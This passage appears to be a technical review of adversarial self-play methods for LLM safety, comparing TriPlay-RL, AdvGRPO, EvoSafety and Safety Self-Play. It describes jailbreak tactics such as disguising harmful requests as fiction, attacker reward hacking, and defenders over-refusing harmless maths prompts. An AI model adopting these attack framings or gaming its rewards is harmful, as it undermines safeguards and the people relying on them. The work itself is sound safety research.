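The test has 3,000 answers. To make it, Tan and colleagues took prompts from the four safety benchmarks and had Qwen3-8B write a harmful answer, a refusal and a safe, helpful answer to each. A second system then labelled the answers. Tan and colleagues call it a "secure multi-party computation system", which is a term from cryptography, but they probably mean a panel of models like the one that labels the training data. They kept an answer only if its label matched the kind Qwen3-8B had been told to write,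 and experts checked the result.

This procedure removes the borderline cases that make safety hard to judge. It could also let an evaluator identify most refusals by their length. The instructions required at least 600 characters in the harmful and helpful answers and at most 100 words in the refusals, and 100 English words come to roughly 600 characters.

A bigger problem is that the test can't support Tan and colleagues' claim that a fixed evaluator falls behind as attacks evolve, because it uses prompts from public benchmarks and answers from one model. A direct check would be to take attacks from late in a run, have people label the answers to them, and compare how well the trained evaluator and a frozen copy of the original match those labels.

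It is also strange that, before training, the 14-billion-parameter evaluator was 42 points more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter one, when the same two Qwen models differ by only 1 to 6 points on the four benchmarks of general ability. One possible cause is that the evaluator must return its verdict in a strict format, which a smaller model might often fail to do. Tan and colleagues don't discuss the gap.

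### What a weak evaluator implies for the smaller runs

If the test is representative, the smaller models trained on very unreliable scores. Random guessing among three equally common classes would be right a third of the time. The 4-billion-parameter evaluator was right 48.2% of the time before training, and the 8-billion-parameter evaluator still misjudged more than a third of the answers after training.

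Unreliable scores don't necessarily ruin training. If the errors are spread evenly, they cancel out over many examples and leave a weaker signal that still points the right way. With an accuracy of *a*, and errors split equally between the two wrong classes, the average reward for safe guidance is:

$$a - \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{3a-1}{2}$$

At 48.2% accuracy, the average reward for guidance shrinks from 1 to 0.22. It is 0.46 at 64.3% accuracy and 0.97 at 98.2%. The average for an unsafe answer is the negative of the average for guidance, and a refusal still averages zero. The smaller defenders would therefore learn more slowly, but they would still learn to prefer guidance to refusals and refusals to unsafe answers.

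Errors that follow a pattern have different effects from random errors. The next table compares three hypothetical evaluators with similar accuracy on a test where the classes are equally common.

| What the evaluator gets wrong | Accuracy | Average reward, unsafe answer | Average reward, refusal | Average reward, safe guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 64.3% | −0.46 | 0 | +0.46 |
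| Guesses between refusals and guidance | 66.7% | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Guesses between unsafe answers and guidance | 66.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator that can't distinguish harmful responses from guidance couldn't train the defender to be safer. The smaller defenders did become safer, so their evaluators could probably make this distinction. But that inference assumes an independent judge scored the benchmarks. Tan and colleagues name GPT-5.2 as the judge for the attacker's tests but don't name one for the defender's.

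An evaluator that confuses refusals with guidance is harder to rule out. The three-level reward is meant to make the defender prefer guidance to a bare refusal. With such an evaluator, the defender would still become safer but would have no reason to prefer guidance. The published results don't include the share of answers that were refusals or the evaluator's accuracy on each class, either of which would help settle the question.

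In the largest run, which produced the best defender, the evaluator's error rate fell from 3.0% to 1.8%. That is a reduction of two fifths, but by the researchers' own measure the reward was already close to correct, so the evaluator had little room to improve. It remained poor in the smaller runs, where it could have improved much more.

### Removing the loop and the penalty

In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues removed the diversity penalty, the closed loop, or both to test what keeps the attacks varied. Without the loop, only the attacker trains. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity of 1,000 generated attacks, so 0 means they are all the same. The weak target is Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B, which gave harmful answers to 60% of attacks before the attacker was trained. The stronger target is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

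| Version | Diversity score | ASR, weak target | ASR, stronger target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Loop, no penalty | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty, no loop | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Without the loop or the penalty, the attacker converged on practically one prompt, which worked almost every time on the weak target and almost never on the stronger one. A test on the weak target alone would have ranked this attacker the best of the four. If the 1,000 attacks came from different seeds, a diversity score of 0.004 would also mean that the rewrites kept almost none of the seeds' content, despite the semantic bonus.

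The loop contributes much more to diversity than the penalty does. Removing the penalty from the full system lowers the diversity score by 0.074, while removing the loop lowers it by 0.432. This agrees with the Self-RedTeam experiment in which an attacker facing a fixed opponent settled on one tactic. The attacker with neither the loop nor the penalty also lost most of its entropy, the randomness in its choice of words, within 400 steps, while both versions with the loop still had theirs after 600.

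The paper's text presents the results more favourably than its table does. It gives the ASR of the version with neither protection as 2.8% on the stronger target, but the correct figure is 0.2%, and 2.8% belongs to the version with the penalty and no loop. The text also describes the full system's ASR as high on both targets, although the 6.6% on Llama-3.1-8B is only about one success in 15 attempts. That rate looks even lower given that the attacker had trained against Llama-3.1-8B, one of the full system's extra training targets.

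The experiment also does not show how much training the evaluator contributes. Removing the loop freezes the defender and the evaluator together, and freezing either could have reduced the variety of attacks. Freezing the defender is the more likely cause, since Self-RedTeam kept its attacks varied with a fixed evaluator. Freezing only the evaluator would have answered the question, but Tan and colleagues report no such run.

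### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

Tan and colleagues don't analyze equilibrium. They don't know whether the three-way game has a Nash equilibrium, what it would look like, or how the models' competing goals trade off. The theorems for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame wouldn't carry over directly, because both assume fixed rewards, and TriPlay-RL's rewards change whenever the evaluator does.

The system also has no control over how fast each model improves relative to the others, beyond its schedule of 200, 50 and 50 steps. Tan and colleagues warn that one model could get too far ahead and destabilise training or push it towards a poor result, but they don't report trying another schedule. They also always start the three roles from the same model. The evaluator results suggest pairing a small attacker and defender with the 14-billion-parameter evaluator instead.

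Tan and colleagues' most serious caution is that the closed loop may amplify the evaluator's errors. Suppose the evaluator wrongly accepts one kind of harmful answer as guidance. The defender earns +1 for such answers and gives more of them, so their share of the evaluator's next training data grows. If most voters label these answers harmful, the new labels correct the evaluator, which is an advantage over a frozen one. If most voters make the same mistake as the evaluator, the labels reinforce it, and the next iteration starts with a more confident evaluator and a worse defender. Tan and colleagues therefore treat the evaluator as an approximation and call for external validation in high-stakes applications.

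## AdvGRPO: a stronger attacker and the loss of variety

TriPlay-RL starts all three roles as copies of one model, and Tan and colleagues worried that one role might get too far ahead of the others. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that when the attacker and defender both start untrained, the defender gets ahead and the training signal fades. AdvGRPO, which they released in June 2026, therefore trains the attacker first. This seems to produce a safer defender, although the evidence comes from few runs. The attacker still settles on nearly the same framing for every request.

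### Training the attacker before the defender

The attacker first trains alone for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model that stays fixed. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose a fairly strong target because the resulting attacks worked better on other models. They can then extend the training to conversations, in which the attacker receives each reply before writing its next message and each message is scored separately.

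Co-training starts from the single-message attacker and an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B defender. The two take turns training, ten steps each, for up to 500 steps. Half of the defender's requests are harmful seeds that the attacker has disguised, and the other half are unchanged harmless seeds. In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame the attacker disguises harmless seeds too, so AdvGRPO's defender gets less practice with innocent requests that look suspicious.

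GPT-4.1 is also the evaluator. It marks each answer to a harmful seed from 0 to 10 on how well it serves the seed's purpose (*a*), how harmful it is (*c*) and how detailed it is (*d*). The attack score is:

$$A = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

The defender's reward is 1 − *A*, where *A* is the attack score, so it loses no reward for an off-topic answer or a flat refusal. An answer with full marks for purpose and detail but none for harm has an attack score of 0.5. The defender could therefore lose up to half its reward for a careful, safe answer if the judge gives that answer credit for serving the seed's purpose. Like Self-RedTeam's reward, this reward tends to favour refusals.

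The attacker has a second reward channel, the prompt score, which rates how faithful its text is to the seed, how well it follows the attacker's instructions and how fluent it is. Attackers that reason before writing have a third channel, because safety-trained reasoning models often refused the task in their reasoning. On harmless seeds, the defender is scored on helpfulness instead.

AdvGRPO normalises each channel within its group before adding the channels together, a technique called GDPO. Suppose four rewrites of one seed get the scores below, with the prompt score weighted half as much as the attack score, as in AdvGRPO.

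| Rewrite | Attack score | Prompt score | Advantage, scores added first | Advantage, scores normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | −0.49 | −0.08 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | −0.74 | −1.08 |
| C | 1 | 0.7 | +1.72 | +1.23 |
| D | 0 | 0.9 | −0.49 | −0.08 |

(The last column omits a final rescaling across the whole batch.) Adding the scores first lets the large differences in attack score outweigh the small ones in prompt score, so failures A and B end up only 0.25 apart. Normalising first puts them 1.00 apart, so the attacker learns more about which failures were better written. But normalising also magnifies noise, so prompt scores as close as 0.81 and 0.79 would produce the same last column.

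### Why an equal start favours the defender

Blocking a weak attack is easier than finding a new one. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a defender facing an untrained attacker therefore soon blocks nearly everything. Most GRPO groups then consist of near-identical failures, which provide almost no training signal.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much of the signal is lost. Tava scored attacks as successes or failures, in groups of 16. Early in training, about 4% of the attacks succeeded, and only 39% of the groups contained anything to learn from. By the end, about 40% of the attacks succeeded, and 89% of the groups contained something to learn from.

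Wen and colleagues had a similar cold-start problem with MAGIC, so they fine-tuned their attacker on a prepared pool of attacks before co-training. AdvGRPO's attacker needs no such pool because it learns from scores alone.

To test the head start, Bullwinkel and colleagues removed it and two other parts of the recipe, one at a time, and ran each version three times. The table gives percentages as means and standard deviations over those runs.

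| Version | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | WildGuardTest ASR | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 95.6 ± 1.8 |
| No separate normalisation | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 2.1 ± 1.4 | 96.8 ± 2.1 |
| Switching sides every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 96.3 ± 1.0 |
| No head start | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 3.1 ± 2.2 | 96.9 ± 1.0 |

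Without the head start, the average ASR was higher on every benchmark. On WildJailbreak, the ten-point gap is no larger than its standard error, so chance could explain it. The spread between runs also tripled there, which suggests the head start may mainly protect against bad runs. Switching sides every step made little difference.

The comparison also doesn't control for the amount of attacker training. Every version got 300 steps of co-training, but in the versions with a head start, the attacker had already trained for 200 steps. The benefit may come from this extra training rather than from doing it first. A run without the head start but with 200 more attacker steps would show whether the order matters.

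A larger attacker also seemed to help. The defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker had an ASR of 4.7% on HarmBench and 21.2% on WildJailbreak, compared with 8.1% and 31.7% for the one trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker. But it also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts (88.8%, compared with 95.6%), so part of the gain may come from extra caution. Each figure comes from a single run. In AdvGame, training against an attacker that never improved gave most of the benefit, so attacker strength probably matters less than having disguised requests to train on.

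In Tava's runs, the attacker pulled ahead even though both models started untrained, so an equal start does not always favour the defender. In each round, the attacker received up to 128 small updates, while the defender, a Phi-4-mini model, received about 12. Developers can apparently shift the balance by changing how much each side trains.

### Uncensored models make poor attackers

Developers can use a model with its refusals removed as an attacker, but training one worked much better in tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues. They tried several models without refusals, including an abliterated Llama, a GPT-4o fine-tuned to be uncensored, and models stripped of refusals by a GRPO method of their own. Given the same attack instructions as the trained attackers, most of these models succeeded against GPT-4.1 in well under a quarter of attempts. The trained attackers succeeded in roughly 70 to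 90%, and also worked well on three models they had never trained against.

Qwen2.5-14B offers the clearest comparison, because the researchers tested it both with and without its refusals. The version without refusals did slightly worse, both in single messages and in conversations, so the ordinary model was evidently not limited by unwillingness to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues limit the finding to relatively small models, although the uncensored GPT-4o, presumably much larger, did no better than the rest.

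The many uncensored models available online are therefore not good attackers as they come, and a safety team has to train its own. It can start from an ordinary model, because training also overcomes refusals. One reasoning model's success rate rose from almost zero to more than 70%. People with worse intentions could train an attacker in the same way, and cost is only a modest barrier, since the Microsoft runs used four GPUs.

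### Whether GRPO is stable enough for co-training

Paulus and colleagues chose DPO for AdvGame partly because GRPO was unstable in their tests. Rewards fluctuated sharply, and the defender's reward on validation prompts declined. The GRPO version of Llama-3.1-8B became extremely cautious. It gave harmful answers to only 1.5% of WildJailbreak attacks, but it answered only 45.6% of the harmless prompts, and its ArenaHard score fell from 33.6 to 20.7.

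Bullwinkel and colleagues report that GRPO co-training can be stable, because the defender's helpfulness on harmless prompts stayed high in every run of the ablation. That rules out the kind of failure AdvGame had on Llama. However, "stable" refers only to helpfulness, and safety still varied a lot between runs, especially without the head start or separate normalisation.

Removing any one of the three parts also left helpfulness high, so no single part explains why AdvGRPO succeeded where AdvGame's version failed. Other differences between the two might explain it. AdvGRPO never updates both models at once, uses GPT-4.1 as its judge instead of a 32-billion-parameter open model, and never trained a Llama defender. Paulus and colleagues had acknowledged that better tuning and reward design might make GRPO work, and AdvGRPO's results support that.

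Bullwinkel and colleagues call their defenders competitive with AdvGame's, but this doesn't show that GRPO is as good as DPO for this purpose. They copied AdvGame's figures from its paper, where different evaluators judged the answers. The same untrained Qwen2.5-7B has a HarmBench ASR of 18.8% in one paper and 31.6% in the other. Relative to those starting points, AdvGRPO's better defender cut ASR by 75% on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak, while AdvGame's cut it by 85% and 88% respectively. The difference in evaluators also explains AdvGRPO's apparent lead on XSTest. Its untrained model answered 95.6% of the harmless prompts and AdvGame's answered 82.4%, and neither rate changed by more than about two points in training.

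### How the attacker narrows

By the end of training, AdvGRPO's attacker almost always presented the harmful request as material for a thriller or crime novel, whatever the request was. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which, as in DeepMind's 2022 experiments, gives the attacker no reason to look for another framing once one works.

Even a small difference in success is enough. Late in one of the co-training runs in Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and all others 52%. Suppose a large group is split evenly between them. The mean is 0.57 and the standard deviation 0.495, so the average advantage is:

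$$\frac{0.62 - 0.57}{0.495} \approx +0.10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.52 - 0.57}{0.495} \approx -0.10$$

The update therefore makes the other attacks rarer, even though more than half of them work. The next group contains fewer of them, and the process repeats. In that run, the most common opening made up at most 16% of the attacks a quarter of the way through, and at least 83% by the end.

Self-RedTeam and TriPlay-RL both kept their attacks more varied when the defender trained as well, which suggests that co-training protects against this. Bullwinkel and colleagues can't confirm it, because they measured variety in attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1. Tava did measure it under co-training. The measure, attack diversity retention (ADR), compares how far apart in meaning the attacks on each request are after *u* updates with how far apart they were at the start:

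$$\text{ADR}(u) = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

Here $d_b$ is the average distance between the attacks written for request *b*. In Tava's three original runs, ADR fell to between 0.61 and 0.63 after 24 updates, while the attacks became far more successful. Longer attacks account for part of the fall. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, ADR was about 0.7, with wide margins of error.

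The follow-up added a run with a frozen defender and one in which the attacker learned at half speed.

| Run | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Co-training | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Co-training, attacker at half speed | 0.995 | 0.705 |

Co-training appears to protect variety very well after 12 updates, but most of the benefit has gone after 24. Tava concludes that training the defender delays the loss of variety but doesn't prevent it, and that changing the reward would be a better remedy.

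The conclusion is plausible, but the defender in this experiment was weak. Late in the co-training run, 57 to 65% of attacks still succeeded against it, so the attacker was under little pressure to find new ones. A defender that learned faster might have kept the attacks varied for longer. Each kind of run was also done only once, and the frozen and co-trained runs already differed noticeably after two updates, before the defender had changed. Tava did not try a different reward either, so the reward's role remains an inference.

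### Why more random wording does not help

The standard way to counter narrowing in GRPO is to keep the model's choice of words random. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods. One adds a bonus to the training objective whenever the entropy of the attacker's first few tokens drops too low. The other, called OPEFO, gives more weight to tokens that raise entropy and less to those that lower it, so that total entropy stays level. They trained three attackers for 200 steps each and sampled eight attacks per request.

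| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| ASR | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance in meaning | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

OPEFO made almost no difference. The bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered ASR by ten points, and it was hard to tune. These results came from a maximum strength of 0.1, while at 0.15 the attacker wrote incoherent text. When the researchers read the attacks, they found that even at 0.1 the attacker had mostly replaced novels with documentaries, screenplays and training courses, and still relied on a harmless fictional or professional pretext.

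Entropy is a poor measure of how varied an attacker's strategies are. Choosing evenly among five strategies adds ln 5, or about 1.6, to the entropy of the whole text. In an attack of 200 tokens, that is 0.008 per token, far too little to notice beside the values in the table. An attacker can therefore raise its entropy much more easily by rewording one strategy than by learning others. Bullwinkel and colleagues limited the entropy bonus to the first five tokens, which gives the choice of strategy more weight, but the attacker can still earn the bonus by varying its opening words.

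### Rewarding new strategies

Researchers were trying to keep attackers varied well before AdvGRPO. In 2024, Hong and colleagues introduced curiosity-driven red-teaming, the source of TriPlay-RL's diversity penalty, and Lee and colleagues trained an attacker to sample diverse attacks instead of concentrating on the most successful one. Later that year, Beutel and colleagues first generated varied goals, then trained the attacker to pursue the goal it was given and rewarded it for differing from its past attempts. Choosing the goal separately removes some of the attacker's incentive to reuse one framing, because a framing that works for one goal may not work for the next.

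Bullwinkel and colleagues propose another reward channel for AdvGRPO that would favour strategies different from those in earlier rounds or elsewhere in the same group. They did not test it. They also suggest giving the attacker several different sets of instructions, which would be simpler.

Later work shows that the details of such a reward matter. *PIPETTE* (2026) deals with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. It reports that an attacker can satisfy ordinary diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies, the same weakness Yu and colleagues saw in TriPlay-RL's penalty. Its own reward compares each attack with a dictionary of known strategies. The dictionary is updated during training, because otherwise the attacker could find one strategy missing from it and repeat that one indefinitely. *CoFiBreak* (2026) also rewards variety of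 strategy and found more kinds of successful attack, but it cannot add new strategies to its list.

Diversity rewards can also disrupt training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity reward slightly lowered the attacker's success on the kinds of request used in training but raised it on others, which is what a safety team would want. With different models and settings, the same reward made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

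Until such rewards are reliable, developers can limit the damage on the defender's side. Bullwinkel and colleagues stop training once the attack score levels off, because beyond that point the defender may overfit to the attacker's few framings. They suspect that these narrow attacks are why their defender did poorly on the DAN jailbreaks. Their most direct suggestion is to also train the defender on jailbreaks from outside the loop. This would help even if the attacker stayed narrow, but someone would have to keep collecting those jailbreaks.

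## Keeping attacks and defences in memory between updates

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest bringing in jailbreaks from outside the loop. If a system stores everything it learns in its weights, each new kind of attack requires another training run, and developers who replace the defender have to start again. EvoSafety, the system in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, keeps much of what it learns outside the weights, in a library of attack techniques and a bank of past attacks. Adding to the bank improves the defence without training, but the largest improvement after the initial training came from retraining a small helper model.

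### What EvoSafety stores

The attacker, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, uses a library of "skills". Each skill has a short program that rewrites requests the way a published jailbreak does, and a written description of the idea behind it. An automated pipeline extracts skills from the jailbreak's code, or from its description if there is no code. A skill enters the library if it succeeds often enough on a test model, treats different requests consistently, and differs enough from existing skills. The pipeline then writes variations on the accepted skills and tests those too.

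Extracted skills succeeded less often than the methods they came from. For one method, the skills succeeded 58.3% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the original code. For another, published without code, the skills succeeded 36.2% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a version reconstructed by hand.

For each seed prompt, the system retrieves two skills, applies both, and shows the attacker the results and whether each one worked on a stand-in target. The attacker then writes its own prompt, which can combine them. The system can add skills to the library without retraining the attacker. The attacker's average success rate across five target models was 84.6% with skills from more than a dozen methods it had never trained on, compared with 92.8% with familiar skills.

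On the other side, the defender's work is split between two models. The protected model stays frozen, and a helper, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, reads each message first. The memory bank contains only attack prompts. It starts with attacks from WildJailbreak, and the system adds the attacker's successes during training. A message is handled in three steps:

1. A retrieval model finds the two stored attacks closest in meaning to the message.
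2. The helper compares the message with them and writes a one-sentence prefix, which either encourages a useful answer or warns of a suspected trick.
3. In Steer mode, the protected model receives the prefix and the message together. In Guard mode, a program checks how the prefix begins and blocks the message if it is a warning.

If developers replace the protected model, they can keep the helper and the memory bank, because the new model only needs ordinary text as input. The researchers used the same trained helper with Qwen3-4B and with Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. All three models already had safety training. Steer mode, unlike Guard mode, needs this training because a prefix can only prompt the model to refuse.

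### Rewarding only faithful attacks

Write *r* for the seed, *a* for the attacker's rewrite and *y* for the protected model's answer. The attacker's reward is:

$$R_A = \mathbb{1}[\text{sim}(a, r) > \tau]\cdot J(r, y), \qquad J \in \{0, \tfrac{1}{2}, 1\}$$

The evaluator, Qwen3Guard, sets *J* to 0 for a safe answer, ½ for a controversial one and 1 for an unsafe one. The first factor is 1 if the rewrite's similarity in meaning to the seed is above a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. A rewrite that fails this test therefore scores 0 even if it draws an unsafe answer.

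Without the first factor, the attacker's reward kept rising while its prompts drifted from their seeds. In one case, the seed was a request for a social security number, but the rewrite contained only rules for formatting the answer, and the evaluator still gave it a high reward. EvoSafety attributes this reward hacking to overfitting to the evaluator.

Some earlier systems compare the seed with the target's answer, which is more direct but means the target has to answer first. Comparing the seed with the rewrite avoids that step. The researchers justify this shortcut by assuming that small changes in a prompt's meaning cause roughly proportional changes in the answer's meaning. They concede that the two similarities may not always agree, and they rely on a correlation they observed.

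The check also has a loophole, because a rewrite can pass by quoting the seed. The researchers' example of the trained attacker's work repeats its seed verbatim. But a thorough disguise might fail the check even if the target interpreted it correctly. The reward therefore probably favours putting a plainly stated request in a new framing over disguising the request.

The helper's reward on attacks runs the other way, with 1 for a safe answer. A helper trained only on attacks learned to warn about everything and made the protected model refuse a school maths problem about an ice-cream truck. The researchers therefore added 1,000 maths problems that a large Llama model had solved in all 16 attempts, so that a wrong answer would probably be the prefix's fault. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns:

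$$0.8 + 0.2\left(1 - \frac{|y|}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

where |*y*| is the answer's length and $L_{\max}$ the maximum length. A correct answer of half the maximum length earns 0.9. Without the length term, nearly every answer in a group would earn the same reward, and GRPO would have nothing to learn from.

### How well the stored attacks protect a model

The skills raised the attacker's average attack success rate on three open models by 36.5 percentage points. The measured rates depend on the judge, though. On GPT-5.1, the rate was 80.5% with Qwen3Guard as the judge, which had also supplied the training reward, and 59.5% with GPT-4.1.

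The researchers tested the defence only on HarmBench attacks that had already worked on the unprotected model, so the ASR without a defence would be 100%. The table gives ASR in percent, averaged over the three protected models. SCR is an earlier defence that adds retrieved safety examples to the prompt.

| Defence | Attacks from Jailbreak-R1 | Methods in the training library | EvoSafety's own attacker |
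|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 34.3 | 18.3 | 25.7 |
| TriPlay-RL | 26.1 | 17.7 | 16.0 |
| EvoSafety, Steer mode | 18.1 | 6.5 | 10.3 |
| The same, with new attacks added to memory | 12.2 | 6.3 | 9.2 |

A helper trained without retrieval had an ASR of 12.8% on the methods in the training library, about twice the 6.5% in the table. Adding more prompts to the bank later made almost no difference on those methods, presumably because the bank already covered them.

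The first column is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers describe Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, as entirely outside the training distribution because none of the skills came from it. But they first fine-tuned the helper on attacks written by Jailbreak-R1, 32 for each harmful request. The last row doesn't test unseen attacks either, because the researchers had added current attack prompts to the bank. They don't say whether these included the test prompts. If so, retrieval could have returned exact matches.

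The methods held out of the training library are a better test. In Steer mode, their ASR averaged 7.4% before the system had any skills from them. The ASR fell to 1.8% after the researchers trained the helper further with those skills, and to 1.2% after they added prompts to memory. The helper evidently resisted many unfamiliar methods from the start, and retraining accounted for most of the later drop.

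In Guard mode, the helper blocked 99.6% of attacks on average, compared with 85.5% for Qwen3Guard, which has 8 billion parameters but was not trained on these attack methods. The helper flagged at least 98% of the Jailbreak-R1 attacks in Guard mode, yet 15 to 22% of them still succeeded in Steer mode. In most of these failures, the protected model must therefore have received a warning and answered anyway.

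### Over-refusal and cost

Over-refusal is the largest gap in the evidence. In Guard mode, the helper let through every problem from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 99.5% of the MMLU questions. Steer mode lowered accuracy on the two by only 0.3 points on average. But the helper's harmless training examples came from the same two datasets. Neither dataset is designed to include harmless requests that look dangerous, so a helper could pass both tests and still block every harmless prompt structured like a jailbreak.

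There is some reason to worry that these defences will refuse harmless requests. AdvGame's Llama defender learned to treat a jailbreak's structure as a sign of harm, and EvoSafety's helper compares every message with past jailbreaks. Before its fine-tuning, the helper refused a maths problem about buying notebooks for three children because one of the stored attacks shown beside it was about buying a child. Fine-tuning was meant to correct this. Testing the helper on XSTest or OR-Bench would give a much better idea of how often it still refuses harmless messages.

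EvoSafety's training takes less compute than updating the protected model, by the researchers' estimate. They calculate compute as parameters times tokens and count an update as twice the compute of generating the text. Suppose a protected model with 8 billion parameters writes answers of 400 tokens, and a helper with 3 billion parameters writes prefixes of 40. In units of a billion parameters times one token, training the protected model directly takes 3 × 8 × 400, or 9,600, per answer. EvoSafety still has to generate the answer, which takes 3,200, but it updates only the helper, which adds 3 × 3 × 40, or 360. The total is 37% of the compute for direct training. The researchers didn't compare actual running times, and their own training took 16 high-end GPUs.

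After training, EvoSafety adds a delay that a retrained defender avoids, because its helper must process every message. The reported delay is about 2.5 milliseconds per message on one Nvidia H100 GPU. That seems too short for the helper to write a whole sentence, since just reading its weights from memory takes nearly 2 milliseconds per token. The figure may be per token or an average over a large batch.

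### Safety Self-Play: replaying failures during training

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, Findings of ACL, July 2026) presents Safety Self-Play, which also keeps a memory but uses it only to choose what the model practises on. The same weights play both attacker and defender. Wang and colleagues call their system the first use of self-play for language-model safety, although Liu and colleagues had released Self-RedTeam seven months before the first version of the paper appeared.

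A judge scores each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (fully harmful). The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − score)/4, so the two always add up to 1. The system keeps two pools of failures. If the attacker's reward is below 0.5, the seed goes into the attack pool, and if the defender's reward is below 0.5, the attack prompt goes into the defence pool. It chooses items for replay by their priority:

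$$\text{priority}_i = (1 - \bar r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}, \qquad c = \sqrt 2$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the item's latest reward, $n_i$ is how often the system has replayed it, and *N* is the number of items in the pool. The first term gives more weight to severe failures, and the second gives more weight to rarely replayed items. The system updates the reward after each replay and removes the item once the reward reaches 0.5.

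In practice the rule mostly selects the least replayed items, because the second term usually outweighs the first. Severity decides between items with similar replay counts. Because the judge gives whole-number scores, every item in a pool has a reward of either 0 or 0.25, so the first terms of two items differ by at most 0.25. Each pool levels off at about 80 items, and at that size the second term is 2.96 for an item that has never been replayed and 2.09 after one replay. The system therefore selects a partial failure that is new to the pool before a complete failure that it has replayed once.

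The threshold also leaves out some failures. Wang and colleagues count a score of 3 as a successful attack in their tests, but an answer with that score gives the defender a reward of exactly 0.5, so the attack never enters the pool.

The next table gives ASR in percent, averaged over six existing attack methods.

| Model | No defence | Self-play without replay | Replay, random choice | Replay by priority |
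|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.3 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Mistral 3 8B | 74.9 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

Self-play alone achieved most of the reduction. Removing replay more than doubled the remaining ASR on Qwen and Llama, but raised it by less than 50% on the other two models. Choosing items at random gave a slightly lower ASR than choosing them by priority in four of the 24 comparisons, three of them on Mistral, although Wang and colleagues claim that the full system, which chooses by priority, had the lowest ASR against every attack.

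Replay also changed how the two players' rewards moved during training. Without replay, the rewards fluctuated around 0.5 with no upward trend, whereas both tended to rise with it. The two rewards for an exchange add up to 1, so they can't both rise on the same exchanges. The increase must come at least partly from the replayed items, so the curves don't show that both players became stronger against each other.

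The training lowered the models' general ability. On three models and six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and knowledge, all 18 scores fell, by 1.6 to 9.2 points. The training used only harmful seeds, and the defenders refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, though the four other defences in the comparison refused more. Without a figure for the original models, the increase in refusals is unknown.

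### Choosing between memory and weights

A defence with a memory can adapt quickly to an attack method it has already met. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested a defence that started with an empty list of rules and faced attacks in batches of 20. After one batch, it had learned rules that cut the attack success rate to nearly zero for each of four attack methods. The later batches used the same method as the first, so the test doesn't measure how the defence handles a new one.

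*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) argues that a memory-based defence can store an attack only after encountering it, and then generalises weakly to variants. EvoSafety has a related weakness, because it retrieves the two closest stored attacks even when neither is similar to the new one. Against a truly new attack, the helper therefore has to rely on its weights.

An older paper, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), makes the most direct comparison between retrieving examples and training on them. It gave five defences one example of each of six jailbreak strategies and had a language model write about 1,000 variations on each. One defence retrieved the five most similar attacks and showed them to a guard model, while another fine-tuned the guard on the variations. Fine-tuning reduced ASR by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on modified versions it had not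 seen. It generalised best of the five and raised refusals of harmless queries the least. Updating weights therefore seems to generalise better than retrieving examples, but the weights can belong to a small separate guard. EvoSafety's helper is also separate, so retraining it doesn't affect the protected model's general ability.

When lessons are stored in a model's weights, new training can undo them. Safety Self-Play removes an attack from its pool once the defender resists it, so the pool can't be used to detect whether that attack starts working again. EvoSafety's bank keeps its old attacks. Editable memories can lose old lessons too. *FORK* (2026) updates written skills instead of weights, and it keeps every past version of the attacker and guard because practising against only the latest opponent can reopen old weaknesses.

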